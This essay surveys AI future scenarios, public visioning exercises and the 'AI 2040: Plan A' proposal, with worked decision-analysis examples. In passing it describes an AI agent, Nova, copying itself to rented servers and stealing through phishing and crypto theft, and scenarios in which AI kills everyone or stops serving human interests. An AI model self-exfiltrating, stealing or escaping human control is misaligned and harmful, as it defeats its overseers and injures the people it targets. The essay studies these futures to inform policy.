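In Plateau, a fictional company called FrontierAI gambles on an enormous training run. The scenario ends better if the run disappoints, because investors leave and society has time to adapt. If the run succeeds, a rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download, and problems follow.

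The Diplomacy scenario begins with an AI agent named Nova, which copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through phishing and thefts from cryptocurrency wallets, before its developer shuts it down. Alarmed governments start to cooperate. The ending depends largely on whether researchers then learn to detect deception in AI systems. In the Take-off scenario, the ending depends on whether AI systems really share human goals, which people find out too late to act on.

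Officials can't choose how a training run turns out, so these three scenarios are most useful for contingency planning. Big AI and Arms race depend more on what governments do. For example, China invades Taiwan in one ending of Arms race and blockades it in the other, and the blockade leads to negotiations. Officials can study Big AI and Arms race to find decisions that would have led to better outcomes.

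The think tank put government policy into its stories, which makes them more believable but harder to use for testing a new policy. In one ending of Big AI, Brussels requires publicly funded models to be open, and in the other it responds to American restrictions with surprise audits and larger fines. To test a different European policy, users first have to remove the one already in the story. The British scenarios assume that the government does nothing until 2030, so officials only have to add their policy, but the Government Office for Science itself called that assumption implausible.

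The short-term details soon became outdated. The Centre for Future Generations used evidence up to April 2025, and in its Plateau scenario progress has mostly stalled by late 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the longest software tasks that AI can complete about half the time. Its estimates, cited by the Government Office for Science, rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Progress could still plateau later, but it did not follow this timetable.

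Both sets describe a wide range of futures without giving probabilities. They are not independent, though, because Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the researcher Hamish Hobbs advised both teams. The British reviewers also included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, whereas the think tank excluded people who worked in the industry. Two of the think tank's advisers came from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027. Agreement between the sets, for instance that AI could start to automate its own development, is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

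### What counts as disruption

The think tank started with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and kept nine. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It left out job loss, which it considered mainly a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes. It also left out public backlash, defined as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely, because it regarded backlash as a cause of other things, such as a safety treaty.

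These are reasonable ways to build a causal model, but the British team gave job losses a separate scale for the same technology. A trade union using the think tank's scenarios would find plenty of unemployment, but mostly as background to stories about powerful companies and rival states.

Choosing which harms to list, and how large each must be to count, involves similar judgements. The Centre for Future Generations defines misuse of AI as large-scale if it kills more than a million people, causes more than $100 billion of damage or changes an election result by more than 3%. This definition would exclude fraud that cost pensioners $50 billion.

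The think tank also left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. That makes sense for emergency planning, which only has to prepare for harmful outcomes. But an official deciding whether to allow open models needs to see the good outcomes as well. In the scenario "A bright winter", open models do keep prices low and features accessible, but only in a world where AI has stopped improving much.

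Even what counts as disruption depends on whose life a writer has in mind. The British report describes Slow Burn as a future in which AI "causes less disruption than expected", evidently meaning disruption to jobs and the economy. In that future, many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance, and hostile states use AI agents to argue with voters online. A parent might call this very disruptive. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its six uncertainties don't focus on social effects such as loneliness, and invites departments to add them.

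In Slow Burn, public opposition is one of the constraints that hold back adoption. According to the report, growth would rise if these "bottlenecks" were overcome. But people who don't want AI in schools or criminal courts have a view about what the future should be like, and calling their opposition a "bottleneck" treats that view as an obstacle to someone else's vision.

The titles of the think tank's endings are even less neutral. In *The cognitive revolution*, which is meant to be the better ending of *Take-off*, AI systems run an economy too complex for people to understand and no longer act only in human interests. People are healthier and richer than ever, but increasingly feel they have lost control. Anyone who sees superintelligence itself as a failure would consider both endings bad.

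### Finding a policy that works in several futures

The British report suggests that officials choose the future they want and backcast from it, test a policy against all five scenarios, or consider how an unexpected shock would change things. In one prompt, officials consider which scenario is "best" for Britain or for their own objective. The office therefore leaves the choice of goal to users, and the health department and the Treasury could choose different goals.

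People can test a policy against several futures without first agreeing on a goal. In the early 2000s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed a method for this called robust decision making. Analysts start with several possible policies and run each through many futures, often thousands generated by a computer. They look for the conditions in which each policy fails, improve the policies and test them again. They want a policy that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Planners more usually agree on a forecast and then look for the policy that suits it best. In robust decision making, analysts can vary assumptions about values as well as facts.

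In an invented example, a government has to decide how companies may release powerful AI models. It can restrict them to approved users, let anyone download them (open), or widen access step by step as the models pass tests (staged). Analysts score each policy out of 10 for security and for access, once assuming slow AI progress and once assuming fast progress.

| Policy | Slow progress: security, access | Fast progress: security, access |
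|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 6, 3 | 8, 4 |
| Open | 6, 9 | 1, 8 |
| Staged | 6, 7 | 7, 6 |

Two groups have to live with the decision. The security group gives security a weight of 0.8 and access a weight of 0.2, and the access group does the reverse. A policy's value to a group is

*V* = *w* × security + (1 − *w*) × access

where *w* is the group's weight on security. For the access group, if progress is slow, open release is worth 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.4 and restriction is worth 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6.

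Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best option in that future for that group. Open release is the access group's best option if progress is slow, so its regret over restriction is 8.4 − 3.6 = 4.8. The other regrets follow in the same way:

| Policy | Security group, slow | Security group, fast | Access group, slow | Access group, fast | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 1.2 | 0 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
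| Open | 0 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Staged | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Staged release isn't the best option in any of the four cases, but its worst regret is a third of the other options' worst regret. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of how likely fast progress is.

The access group still prefers open release, because it is that group's best option in both futures. But the calculation gives the two groups a basis for bargaining. Under staged release, the access group could lose up to 1.6 points and the security group only 0.4, so the access group could fairly ask for something in return.

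The choice of futures also affects the result. Britain's health department adapted three of the five official scenarios and treated advanced AI as a certainty, which left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier. If the government in the example likewise tested only fast progress, the worst regret would fall from 4.8 to 1.8 for restriction but stay at 4.8 for open release. Restriction would then look much better than open release, even with the same scores and weights. If the government tested only slow progress, open release would be both groups' first choice.

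### When the method breaks down

A weight of 0.8 means the security group would give up one point of security for four points of access. Some people refuse any such trade, perhaps because they believe nobody has the right to impose a risk of catastrophe on others, however useful the product.

Analysts can treat some of these objections as minimum scores. Requiring that security never fall below 5 rules out open release, which scores 1 when progress is fast. Adding the same minimum for access also rules out restriction, leaving only staged release. But if one group insists on at least 8 for security when progress is fast and the other insists on at least 5 for access, no policy satisfies both, and changing the weights won't help. People who think nobody should build such models can't express that view in this table.

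The method also assumes that a point of regret matters equally to both groups. Suppose the access group consists of patients who need the models to find treatments, and each point matters four times as much to them. Multiplying their regrets by four raises the worst regret for staged release to 6.4. Open release becomes the best option under this method because its worst regret, which belongs to the security group, stays at 4.8. Whether to weight the regrets, and by how much, is a judgment about fairness that can't be derived from the scores.

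Finally, the best policy might be missing from the table. Without staged release, the calculation would have ended in a tie between restriction and open release. In robust decision making, analysts reduce this risk by designing new policies once they see where the old ones fail. Open release fails only on security when progress is fast, so they might suggest strengthening the country's cyber defences before opening the models. If that policy scored 6 for security and 8 for access in both futures, its worst regret would be 0.8, half that of staged release. It would also cost public money, which neither group included in its scores.

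## What people describe when asked for an AI future they want

The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 that the security and access groups gave their goals in the release example were invented for the calculation. A real government would have to find out what people want from AI. Several projects have tried to do this since 2017, but their organisers usually decided part of the answer before consulting anyone else.

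### Twelve outcomes to choose from

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible outcomes in *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book about AI. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises them in a sentence or so each. They fall roughly into five groups:

- An AI rules or guards people. The "Benevolent Dictator" enforces strict rules that most people accept, and the "Zookeeper" keeps some humans around who feel like zoo animals. The "Protector God" hides so well that many people doubt it exists. The "Gatekeeper" interferes only to stop anyone from building another superintelligence.
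- People live in peace with cyborgs and uploaded minds. The "Libertarian Utopia" also includes superintelligences and relies on property rights, while the "Egalitarian Utopia" abolishes property and guarantees everyone an income.
- People confine a superintelligence and use what it produces, for good or ill ("Enslaved God").
- AI replaces people, either by getting rid of them ("Conquerors") or by giving them a graceful exit ("Descendants").
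- Nobody builds superintelligence, because a surveillance state bans the research ("1984"), society gives up modern technology ("Reversion") or humanity destroys itself first.

In the online *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) asked readers which AI future they preferred, whether they wanted superintelligence at all, who should control it and whether life should spread into the cosmos. The published results cover the first 14,866 respondents. They chose to take a survey that accompanied a book on AI, so their preferences are a poor guide to what the public wants.

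Also, none of the list's twelve scenarios is an ordinary democracy that decides not to build superintelligence. Readers who would rather not have it can choose a police state, a pre-technological society or extinction, or accept one superintelligence as a guard against others. The "Egalitarian Utopia" has no superintelligences and is more inviting, but it also comes with cyborgs, uploaded minds and the end of property.

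### Visions with a required happy ending

Between 2020 and 2021 the World Economic Forum consulted more than 150 experts, including economists, AI researchers and science-fiction writers, about good futures in which AI can do most of what people now call work. Russell and Susskind (2021), in *6 positive AI visions for the future of work*, list what came out:

| Vision | What happens |
|---|---|
| Shared economic prosperity | The world economy is ten times larger and the benefits are widely shared |
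| Realigned companies | Large companies develop AI that benefits humanity, without holding too much power |
| Flexible labour markets | People get time and support to move into newly created professions |
| Human-centric AI | Society decides against excessive automation and taxes it where necessary |
| Fulfilling jobs | Machines do the dangerous and boring tasks |
| Civic empowerment and human flourishing | A basic income covers people's needs, and they find meaning in unpaid activities |

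A government could pursue several of these at once, but it would struggle to combine "Human-centric AI", which protects jobs from automation, with "Civic empowerment", which relies on automation to free people from jobs. Participants were divided in the same way. Some welcomed the end of traditional work and usually supported a universal basic income. Others called such an income an admission of failure and expected people to keep earning money from therapy, tutoring and other services that customers want from a human. Both camps wanted to change education, but preparing children for a life of leisure would presumably require different teaching than preparing them for these jobs.

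Even "widely shared" can mean several things. Suppose that one person earns $10,000 and another $90,000, and that their combined income grows tenfold, to $1 million:

| How they share it | Poorer person | Richer person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both incomes grow tenfold | $100,000 | $900,000 | $800,000 |
| They split the increase equally | $460,000 | $540,000 | $80,000 |
| They split everything equally | $500,000 | $500,000 | None |

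The poorer person is at least ten times richer in every row, so each outcome could be called "shared prosperity". People who all endorsed that phrase could still fight bitterly over the tax rates that distinguish these outcomes.

Techdirt's *How We Created A Virtual Workshop* describes an online event its designers ran for about 90 of the project's invitees. Groups drew up a "dashboard" of things that a good society should improve, and another group worked out how pursuing those measures could go badly wrong. Later the designers announced an earthquake halfway through an exercise to see how each group's imagined institutions would cope. These precautions were sensible because the designers, who also found that utopias tend to be boring, worried that fixing a positive outcome beforehand would remove the surprises that make scenario planning useful.

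The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, fixed much more in advance in its 2022 contest. According to its *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams from 44 countries competed for up to $100,000 by describing the world in 2045. Each team submitted a year-by-year timeline, two stories about a day in someone's life, answers to set questions and a piece of art or other media. Entries had to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task, had existed for at least five years. They also had to assume that the United States, the European Union and China were in an uneasy balance, that there had been no major wars, and that the future was looking bright.

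The winning entries still differed about who should govern. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) reports that a team from two Cambridge research centres took second prize with a world run by a single, fairly centralised AI system. In "Digital Nations", a joint third-place winner from a Kenyan team, people instead find belonging and representation in virtual communities, according to a Future of Life Institute podcast.

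The rules also led at least one entrant to describe a future they didn't believe in. In another episode of the Future of Life Institute series, this entrant guessed that humanity would survive because AGI would arrive much more slowly than in the entry. The entrant called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to develop that fast and for people to handle it well enough. The contest required AGI to exist by 2040, which left little room for the slow development the entrant expected. The institute wanted to counter the dystopias that dominate films and news, and the contest was a reasonable way to do that. But the entries can't show whether people want AGI, because every team had to include it.

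### Two alternatives to the race for AGI

The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit, took almost the opposite approach in August 2025. Its AI Pathways project describes two futures that avoid a centralised race to AGI:

- In the "Tool AI" pathway, developers build powerful, controllable and often narrow systems that assist people and have little ability to act on their own. These systems deliver many of the benefits that people expect from AGI.
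- In the "d/acc" pathway, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, many communities develop technology from the bottom up and give priority to protection against attacks and disasters.

Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both reports after interviewing experts, and revised them over several rounds of feedback. The scenarios run to 2035, and Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents them as material for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements". The institute also commissioned forecasting questions about milestones in each pathway. The answers can suggest whether the world is heading towards one of these futures, but not whether that future is desirable.

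Someone could easily want both Tool AI and d/acc. In the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), Erkers discusses how to combine them and the possible drawbacks of decentralisation. Combining them can be difficult, as an invented example shows. Several hospitals share software that finds security flaws in their networks, and a technician at each hospital approves every repair. This is Tool AI and nobody runs it centrally, so it should satisfy supporters of both pathways. Then one hospital, because attackers work faster than its technician, changes its copy to make repairs without approval. A supporter of Tool AI would want the change forbidden, but enforcing the ban at every hospital would require the kind of central authority that d/acc is meant to avoid.

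The Foresight Institute lists 13 contributors for each pathway and no one for both, so contributors could improve the future they knew best without having to settle a case like this one.

### A shared vision and conflicting actions

Backcasting makes such conflicts harder to avoid because participants must propose concrete steps. RAND (2025) describes a June 2024 workshop that combined backcasting from hopeful AI futures with lessons from history. A later workshop, on open-source AI, provides better evidence of what happens to agreement as participants work out the steps.

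*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an event for which 75 people registered. After a day of talks, participants worked in mixed groups of seven to nine. Each group imagined the world it wanted to live in ten years later, then proposed actions and listed questions for researchers. The groups largely agreed that they wanted a world with shared prosperity, social and economic justice, strong communities, democratic control of AI, personal control over data, and a healthy environment. They saw openness as a foundation for all of these.

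The proposed actions were less consistent with each other. One was a "safe harbor for open developers", which would protect people who release models from legal penalties, while another would hold developers liable for foreseeable harms. One group wrote both that openness "is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and that systems should be "closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities".

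Smith and colleagues found that these proposals reflected different ideas of what openness is for. Some participants valued it in itself, while others valued it only so far as it helped people or shifted power. Releasing a model's data and code satisfies the first group, but the second would also ask whether a community without computers or training can use the model, and whether that community ever agreed to hand over its data.

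Some of these conflicts look negotiable. A law could hold developers liable only for harms they could have foreseen, though people would then disagree about what a developer ought to foresee. Participants suggested that governments buy open systems by default, with narrow exceptions where openness would endanger vulnerable groups. Someone would still have to decide which exceptions are valid, and a company that wants to keep its model secret would have an incentive to claim one.

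The workshop is good evidence that broad agreement can coexist with incompatible proposals, but it can't show how often this happens. Smith and colleagues inferred most of the tensions afterwards from contradictory notes, since participants seldom disagreed openly. The organisers also chose not to push for consensus, so nobody knows which conflicts another day of bargaining would have resolved.

In July 2026 the non-profit Partnership on AI tried starting with actions people could agree on. Its *Planning for More Than One Future* describes how 46 people from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations considered two very different economic futures, then worked backwards to steps worth taking in 2026 whichever one came about. As in robust decision making, a union and an AI company wouldn't need to share a goal to support such a step.

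### Hopes for oneself and fears for society

Most people will never attend a workshop like these. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, instead paid people in the United States to write short stories about how personal chatbots could affect individuals and society. The writers then explained why those effects mattered to them. The team discarded stories on other subjects, as well as those whose supposed authors withdrew when told that AI had probably written them, which left 106. Some of these described more than one kind of effect:

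| | Stories with benefits | Stories with harms |
|---|---|---|
| For individuals | 47 | 40 |
| For society | 5 | 26 |

The individual benefits included better-organised days, faster learning and more confidence. When writers described society, they mostly imagined unemployment, misinformation and a few powerful technology companies. Many people apparently find it easier to picture a chatbot improving their own life than improving their country. This is a problem for building a shared vision out of individual wishes, because people could all have excellent assistants and still live in a society that none of them wants.

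The explanations show how values affect these judgements. One writer hoped that chatbots would offer "a friend, an ear" to people in their worst moments. Another, who valued human connection, wondered what would happen to it once nobody could tell a person's words from a machine's. A trial showing that chatbots make lonely people feel better would delight the first writer but might make the second more worried.

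The evidence on writers' backgrounds is much weaker. Harms appeared in 30 of the 51 stories by White writers (59%) and in 24 of the 55 by other writers (44%). Kieslich and colleagues tested nine characteristics, such as age and income, in each of two models, and this was the only statistically significant association they found. They describe the analysis as exploratory. At the usual 5% threshold, 18 tests would produce about one such result by chance.

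Much larger studies followed. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* reports that 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Classifiers built on Claude sorted the answers, according to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Asked 81,000 People What They Want from AI*. The three most common wishes were again mostly personal. Professional excellence came first, at 19%, followed by help with managing life and personal transformation, at 14% each, according to daily.dev's *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

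Where the percentage for a goal is low, the other respondents may have talked about something else rather than rejected it. To distinguish these cases, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) codes whether each respondent wants a value, rejects it, has mixed feelings about it or doesn't mention it.

Anthropic also found that hope and alarm "didn't divide people into camps", in a passage Sim quotes in *81,000 People Share their Views on AI*. The same person could value a chatbot's emotional support and fear becoming dependent on it. If that is typical, the release example is too simple in giving each group a fixed weight on security, because many people would want to give different weights on different days.

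The general public gives a different list. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 48% ranked curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%. Health also leads in other countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude surveys, found that people consistently expect the most from AI in healthcare, and that Indians and Nigerians often associate AI with progress and modernisation.

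Curing disease is probably the most widely shared goal for AI. But respondents answered individually and never had to agree on how to reach it. A supporter of Tool AI would look for cures with specialised systems, while someone else might accept the danger of superintelligence because they think it would find cures sooner.

### Three visions that compete for influence

People who campaign about AI have to say what they would risk and what they would forbid. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could kill everyone; the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies how AI harms marginalised people.

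| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good future | Humanity survives, and any other benefits depend on that | Growth and abundance, perhaps even among the stars | Technology serves marginalised communities, who help to design it |
| Who should bring it about | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Communities, with a fairer share of power and resources |
| The main obstacle | A race between developers who don't take the danger seriously enough | Regulation and pessimism | Research driven by profit, hype and existing hierarchies |
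| What to stop | Superintelligence, through a worldwide "off switch" | Rules that slow technology down | Any system that harms the people it affects |

MIRI and Andreessen disagree largely about facts. Proof that a superintelligence would do what people want would remove MIRI's main reason for stopping it, and proof that it would kill everyone would rule out the growth Andreessen hopes for. Neither proof would settle DAIR's disagreement with Andreessen, because someone would still control even a perfectly obedient superintelligence. DAIR wants the people affected by technology to have power over it, including the power to refuse it, whereas Andreessen's text treats success in the market as a sign that a product deserves to exist.

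MIRI and DAIR both want people to be able to say no to some technology. But MIRI's worldwide off switch needs a strong central authority, whereas DAIR wants to move power away from the centre. They would also veto different things. For example, DAIR's approach could lead a neighbourhood to reject a police surveillance system that poses no threat to human survival.

Oldenburg and Papyshev criticise all three for treating the future as fixed unless people adopt one particular remedy. This seems unfair, at least to MIRI, since a doctor who says an infection will kill the patient without antibiotics is not a fatalist and may be right. Their comparison also rests on one text from each camp, and the texts had different purposes. MIRI's sets out a problem and DAIR's explains how DAIR does research, so neither describes a whole society as a scenario would.

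Oldenburg and Papyshev also see these visions in government policy. They find Andreessen's outlook in a 2025 American executive order that presents AI as a race for leadership, and a mixture of MIRI's and DAIR's concerns in the work of Britain's AI Security Institute. They acknowledge that they can't say how the ideas reached policy.

### Who was missing

Most of the people who wrote these visions in any detail were experts or enthusiasts. Of the 75 who registered for the openness workshop, 41 were academics and seven worked in government, and most lived in the United States. The organisers had sought people with experience of open-source software, or of AI's effects on equity, rights and sustainability, so it is unsurprising that the group put openness and social justice at the centre of its ideal world. A group of Andreessen's admirers would probably have agreed just as easily on a different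 vision. The contributors to AI Pathways came mainly from technology companies, research and non-profits, and none represented a trade union or a political party.

Anthropic's interviews reached far more people, but all of them had already signed up for its product. Kieslich and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that the people most exposed to AI's harms, such as those on low incomes, are often the least likely to engage with it. A call-centre worker who lost her job to a chatbot and never opened an account would not have been invited.

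## AI 2040: a recommended path to superintelligence

Surveys and workshops have produced many hopes for AI but few dated routes to them. AI 2040: Plan A describes one in a story that runs year by year to 2040. Six people wrote it for the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, which published it in July 2026. They recommend the future it describes.

Largely the same team had published AI 2027 as a forecast in April 2025. In that scenario, companies use AI to speed up AI research until nobody can keep up, and the story then splits into two endings. In one, AI kills everyone. In the other, the developers return to a safer design at the last moment, and a tiny group of people ends up with enormous power. Millions of people read AI 2027, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario gave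 readers no plan to follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, compares its less terrible ending to a desperate last throw in a football game.

### Testing a policy by writing out its success

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, uses a method it calls "scenario scrutiny", which means trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which a policy succeeds. If the attempt fails, the policy is probably weaker than it looked, or has side effects that its supporters haven't admitted.

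A short policy paper could propose that the United States and China agree to track all chips that can train advanced AI, and stop there. Someone writing a scenario also has to decide what happens to the chips that companies have already sold. AI 2040 estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them, which leaves 1.5% for a secret project, and calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The deal therefore has to achieve its purpose in about that time.

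Another problem appears once AI makes economies grow quickly. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, imagines an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. If they started out equal, then after ten years the American economy would be larger by a factor of

(2.5 / 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3,

which could easily start an arms race. The authors respond by confining the fastest growth to special economic zones that all the countries involved can monitor.

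The scenario does not scrutinize American politics in this way. Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and some of the text of Plan A, explains that America makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when that benefits them. The method can therefore suggest whether the deal would work once a wise president proposes it, but not whether any president would propose it. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), thought that a government that believed in superintelligence would simply take over the AI companies, a case that none of the project's plans covers.

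Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected that it isn't very hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. The AI Futures Project replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that it was very hard, because ideas they liked kept contradicting other parts of the story and they had to choose between them. They are right that contradictions can expose a bad idea, but a story without contradictions can still be extremely unlikely.

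### From the 2029 deal to the 2040 handover

| When | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the American presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence |
| Early 2030s | AI improves under a shared ceiling, and companies publish their research |
| 2033 | Americans start to receive a citizen's dividend of $25,000 a year |
| Mid-2030s | AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and both governments pause there |
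| 2035 | The dividend reaches $1.6 million a year |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans still have jobs |
| 2040 | Humans give AI the final say over a few ultimate powers, and superintelligence follows |

Without the deal, the authors expect superintelligence in about 2030.

The United States and China don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Only a few companies design advanced chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can order them to sell only to licensed customers. Inspectors trace older chips through sales records. The chips then go to data centres that both sides can monitor. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add at most about 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

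Companies must also publish how they train their models and what research they are doing, which AI 2040 calls "total research transparency". This lets rivals catch up, so that dozens of companies in several countries reach the frontier, and it lets outsiders check which values a company is training into its AI. The finished models stay private because a secret project could misuse them. Companies would have much less reason to invent new algorithms if they had to give them away. AI 2040 intends this effect, because the discovery of an algorithm can't be undone.

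Computing power keeps growing while the deal lasts, so if the deal collapsed after some years, companies would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much as before. "AI 2040" therefore recommends that each side be able to destroy the other's new data centres. In the story, China builds its new data centres in Canada, within easy reach of the United States, and America builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal fails, the new data centres are destroyed and the race restarts from roughly where it stopped.

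Until the mid-2030s, both governments raise the ceiling on AI capability together. They then hold it at the level of top human experts for several years. During this pause, developers keep the systems in guarded data centres, watch them closely and use them to work out how to make more powerful AI trustworthy. The pause can continue indefinitely if the developers don't succeed. People also debate which values AI should have, in a short version of the "long reflection" that some philosophers want before humanity makes irreversible choices.

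The dividend shows how hard it is to keep such a detailed story consistent. It rises 64-fold in two years, but according to Rodriguez and Cox, governments in the plan cap economic growth at one doubling a year, so the economy can grow at most fourfold in that time. The dividend's share of the economy would have to grow sixteenfold, which is impossible if the share starts above about 6%. AI 2040 adjusts its dollar figures for extreme falls in prices, which may explain the gap, but the $1.6 million figure shouldn't be compared with a present-day salary.

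The last step divides government into two layers. Humans keep what Alexander calls the "policy layer", so the American president and China's leader still make day-to-day decisions. AI systems take over the "sovereignty layer", which includes control of nuclear weapons. If a leader attempts a coup or orders a nuclear strike for no reason, the AI refuses. The argument is that once AI is trustworthy, the worst remaining dangers come from people.

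This arrangement is clear for an unprovoked nuclear strike but not for many other emergencies. Suppose a president postpones an election because of an epidemic. Somebody has to judge whether this is a health measure or the beginning of a coup, and in Plan A an AI makes the final judgement. The power to block a coup therefore includes some power over ordinary policy. The handover is also hard to square with the authors' wish to keep progress reversible, because people could take these powers back only if the AI systems let them.

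### The other plans and the odds

The authors compare Plan A with four other ways the United States could respond:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| B: Fight China | Sabotages rival projects to gain time |
| C: Burn the lead | Uses its lead over China to slow down briefly for safety |
| D: Race | Lets companies build superintelligence as fast as they can |
| S: Shut it all down | Seeks a halt to the development of more capable AI |

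They regard Plan D as close to the present course. The subtitle of their announcement calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of", and they put the chance that something like it happens at 5% to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". Together these figures give a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

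The team also estimates a chance of about 10% that a covert project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and a chance of about 50% that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade by then. It therefore worries less about inspectors missing a hidden data centre than about governments losing interest in the agreement.

If the deal has a 50% chance of decaying and the overall chance of catastrophe is 15%, then at most 30% of decayed deals (0.15 / 0.5) can end in catastrophe, even if no other deals do. Yet Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI would turn on people under current conditions. For these estimates to be consistent, a failed deal would have to leave the world considerably safer than no deal. That could be true if the years of research helped and both sides destroyed the new data centres, but it would be hard to get two governments to destroy them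 just after their agreement had fallen apart.

### Which parts are aims and which are forecasts

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the team paid to criticise its drafts, published his objections as "Selective Optimism". He argues that readers can't tell which parts of the story the team wants and which it included for realism. The 2040 handover could be the best future the team can imagine, the best one it considers feasible, or the one it thinks will persuade people. Ngo would prefer a far slower handover. In the story, AI safety becomes a proper science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039 and hand over power in 2040, which gives ordinary citizens almost no time to understand the change and consent to it.

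AI 2040 treats governments' adoption of Plan A as a recommendation and the effects that follow as predictions. The 8% employment rate is therefore a prediction. The handover is harder to classify, because governments choose it, but at a speed that depends on predictions about research. In their reply to Krier, the authors write that they "wish we could have done better" at separating recommendations from predictions, and they point to a supplement that lists their assumptions. They also think the problem is inherent in the format.

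Ngo advised removing every date after the deal from AI 2040, since nobody can know how fast the research will go or what citizens will vote for. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that critics would have mocked a story without dates, and adds that its authors would also like a slower handover. If so, the title contains a date they don't insist on. Readers who see only the title could conclude that AI 2040 recommends putting AI in charge by 2040, when it recommends delaying superintelligence by ten years. People similarly dropped the condition from the energy agency's sentence about oil fields.

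Short summaries also cause the opposite misunderstanding. Axios' *First look* (2026) reduced the advice to "slow everything down", although the economy in Plan A roughly doubles every year. Ngo doubts that anyone wants change that fast, including most people who campaign for faster technology. He worries that Plan A makes slower and better futures look politically impossible, because its authors are known for their concern about safety. This worry seems fair, because presenting a compromise as the ideal leaves no room for further concessions.

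### Whether China would sign

Alexander says China might agree because it shares many American fears about AI and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. The commentator Yishan replied that China would plausibly accept equality but would reject any deal that locked in American superiority. Mowshowitz concedes that if this is right, there is probably no deal that both countries would accept, because America would insist on staying ahead. He adds that the story rebalances some things, such as each country's share of robots, and that many peace treaties looked impossible until governments signed them.

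China may also not believe it is losing. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. Kokotajlo answered that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but both countries have to agree to a treaty at the same time. If only the country that is behind wants to stop the race, the country that is ahead will refuse, whichever one it is.

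The essay's best objection is that the plan includes no court, vote or other procedure for settling disputes after both countries have signed. In the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators consider this dangerous and Chinese regulators don't, so the president telephones Xi Jinping, the two threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban. Each country would give its greatest rival the power to destroy part of its economy without knowing how they would settle a disagreement before either used that power. A country that relied less on AI might trigger the destruction deliberately, to hurt its rival more than itself.

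Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to add, would welcome a better design, and still thought its version was better than no agreement. The last point may be right, but it doesn't make the deal easier to sign, because a president would have to justify a specific risk to the economy by citing a danger that many voters doubt.

Monitoring is another problem. Full privacy, meaning that nobody stores a user's conversations with an AI, would be guaranteed on at most 100,000 chips' worth of computing power. Up to 100 million chips would offer a weaker guarantee, and up to 100 billion would offer none. If all three limits were reached, about one millionth of the world's AI computing would be fully private, in a society that uses AI for nearly everything. The writer Ramez Naam called this sort of plan "a recipe for authoritarianism", though he accepted that the opposite was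 intended.

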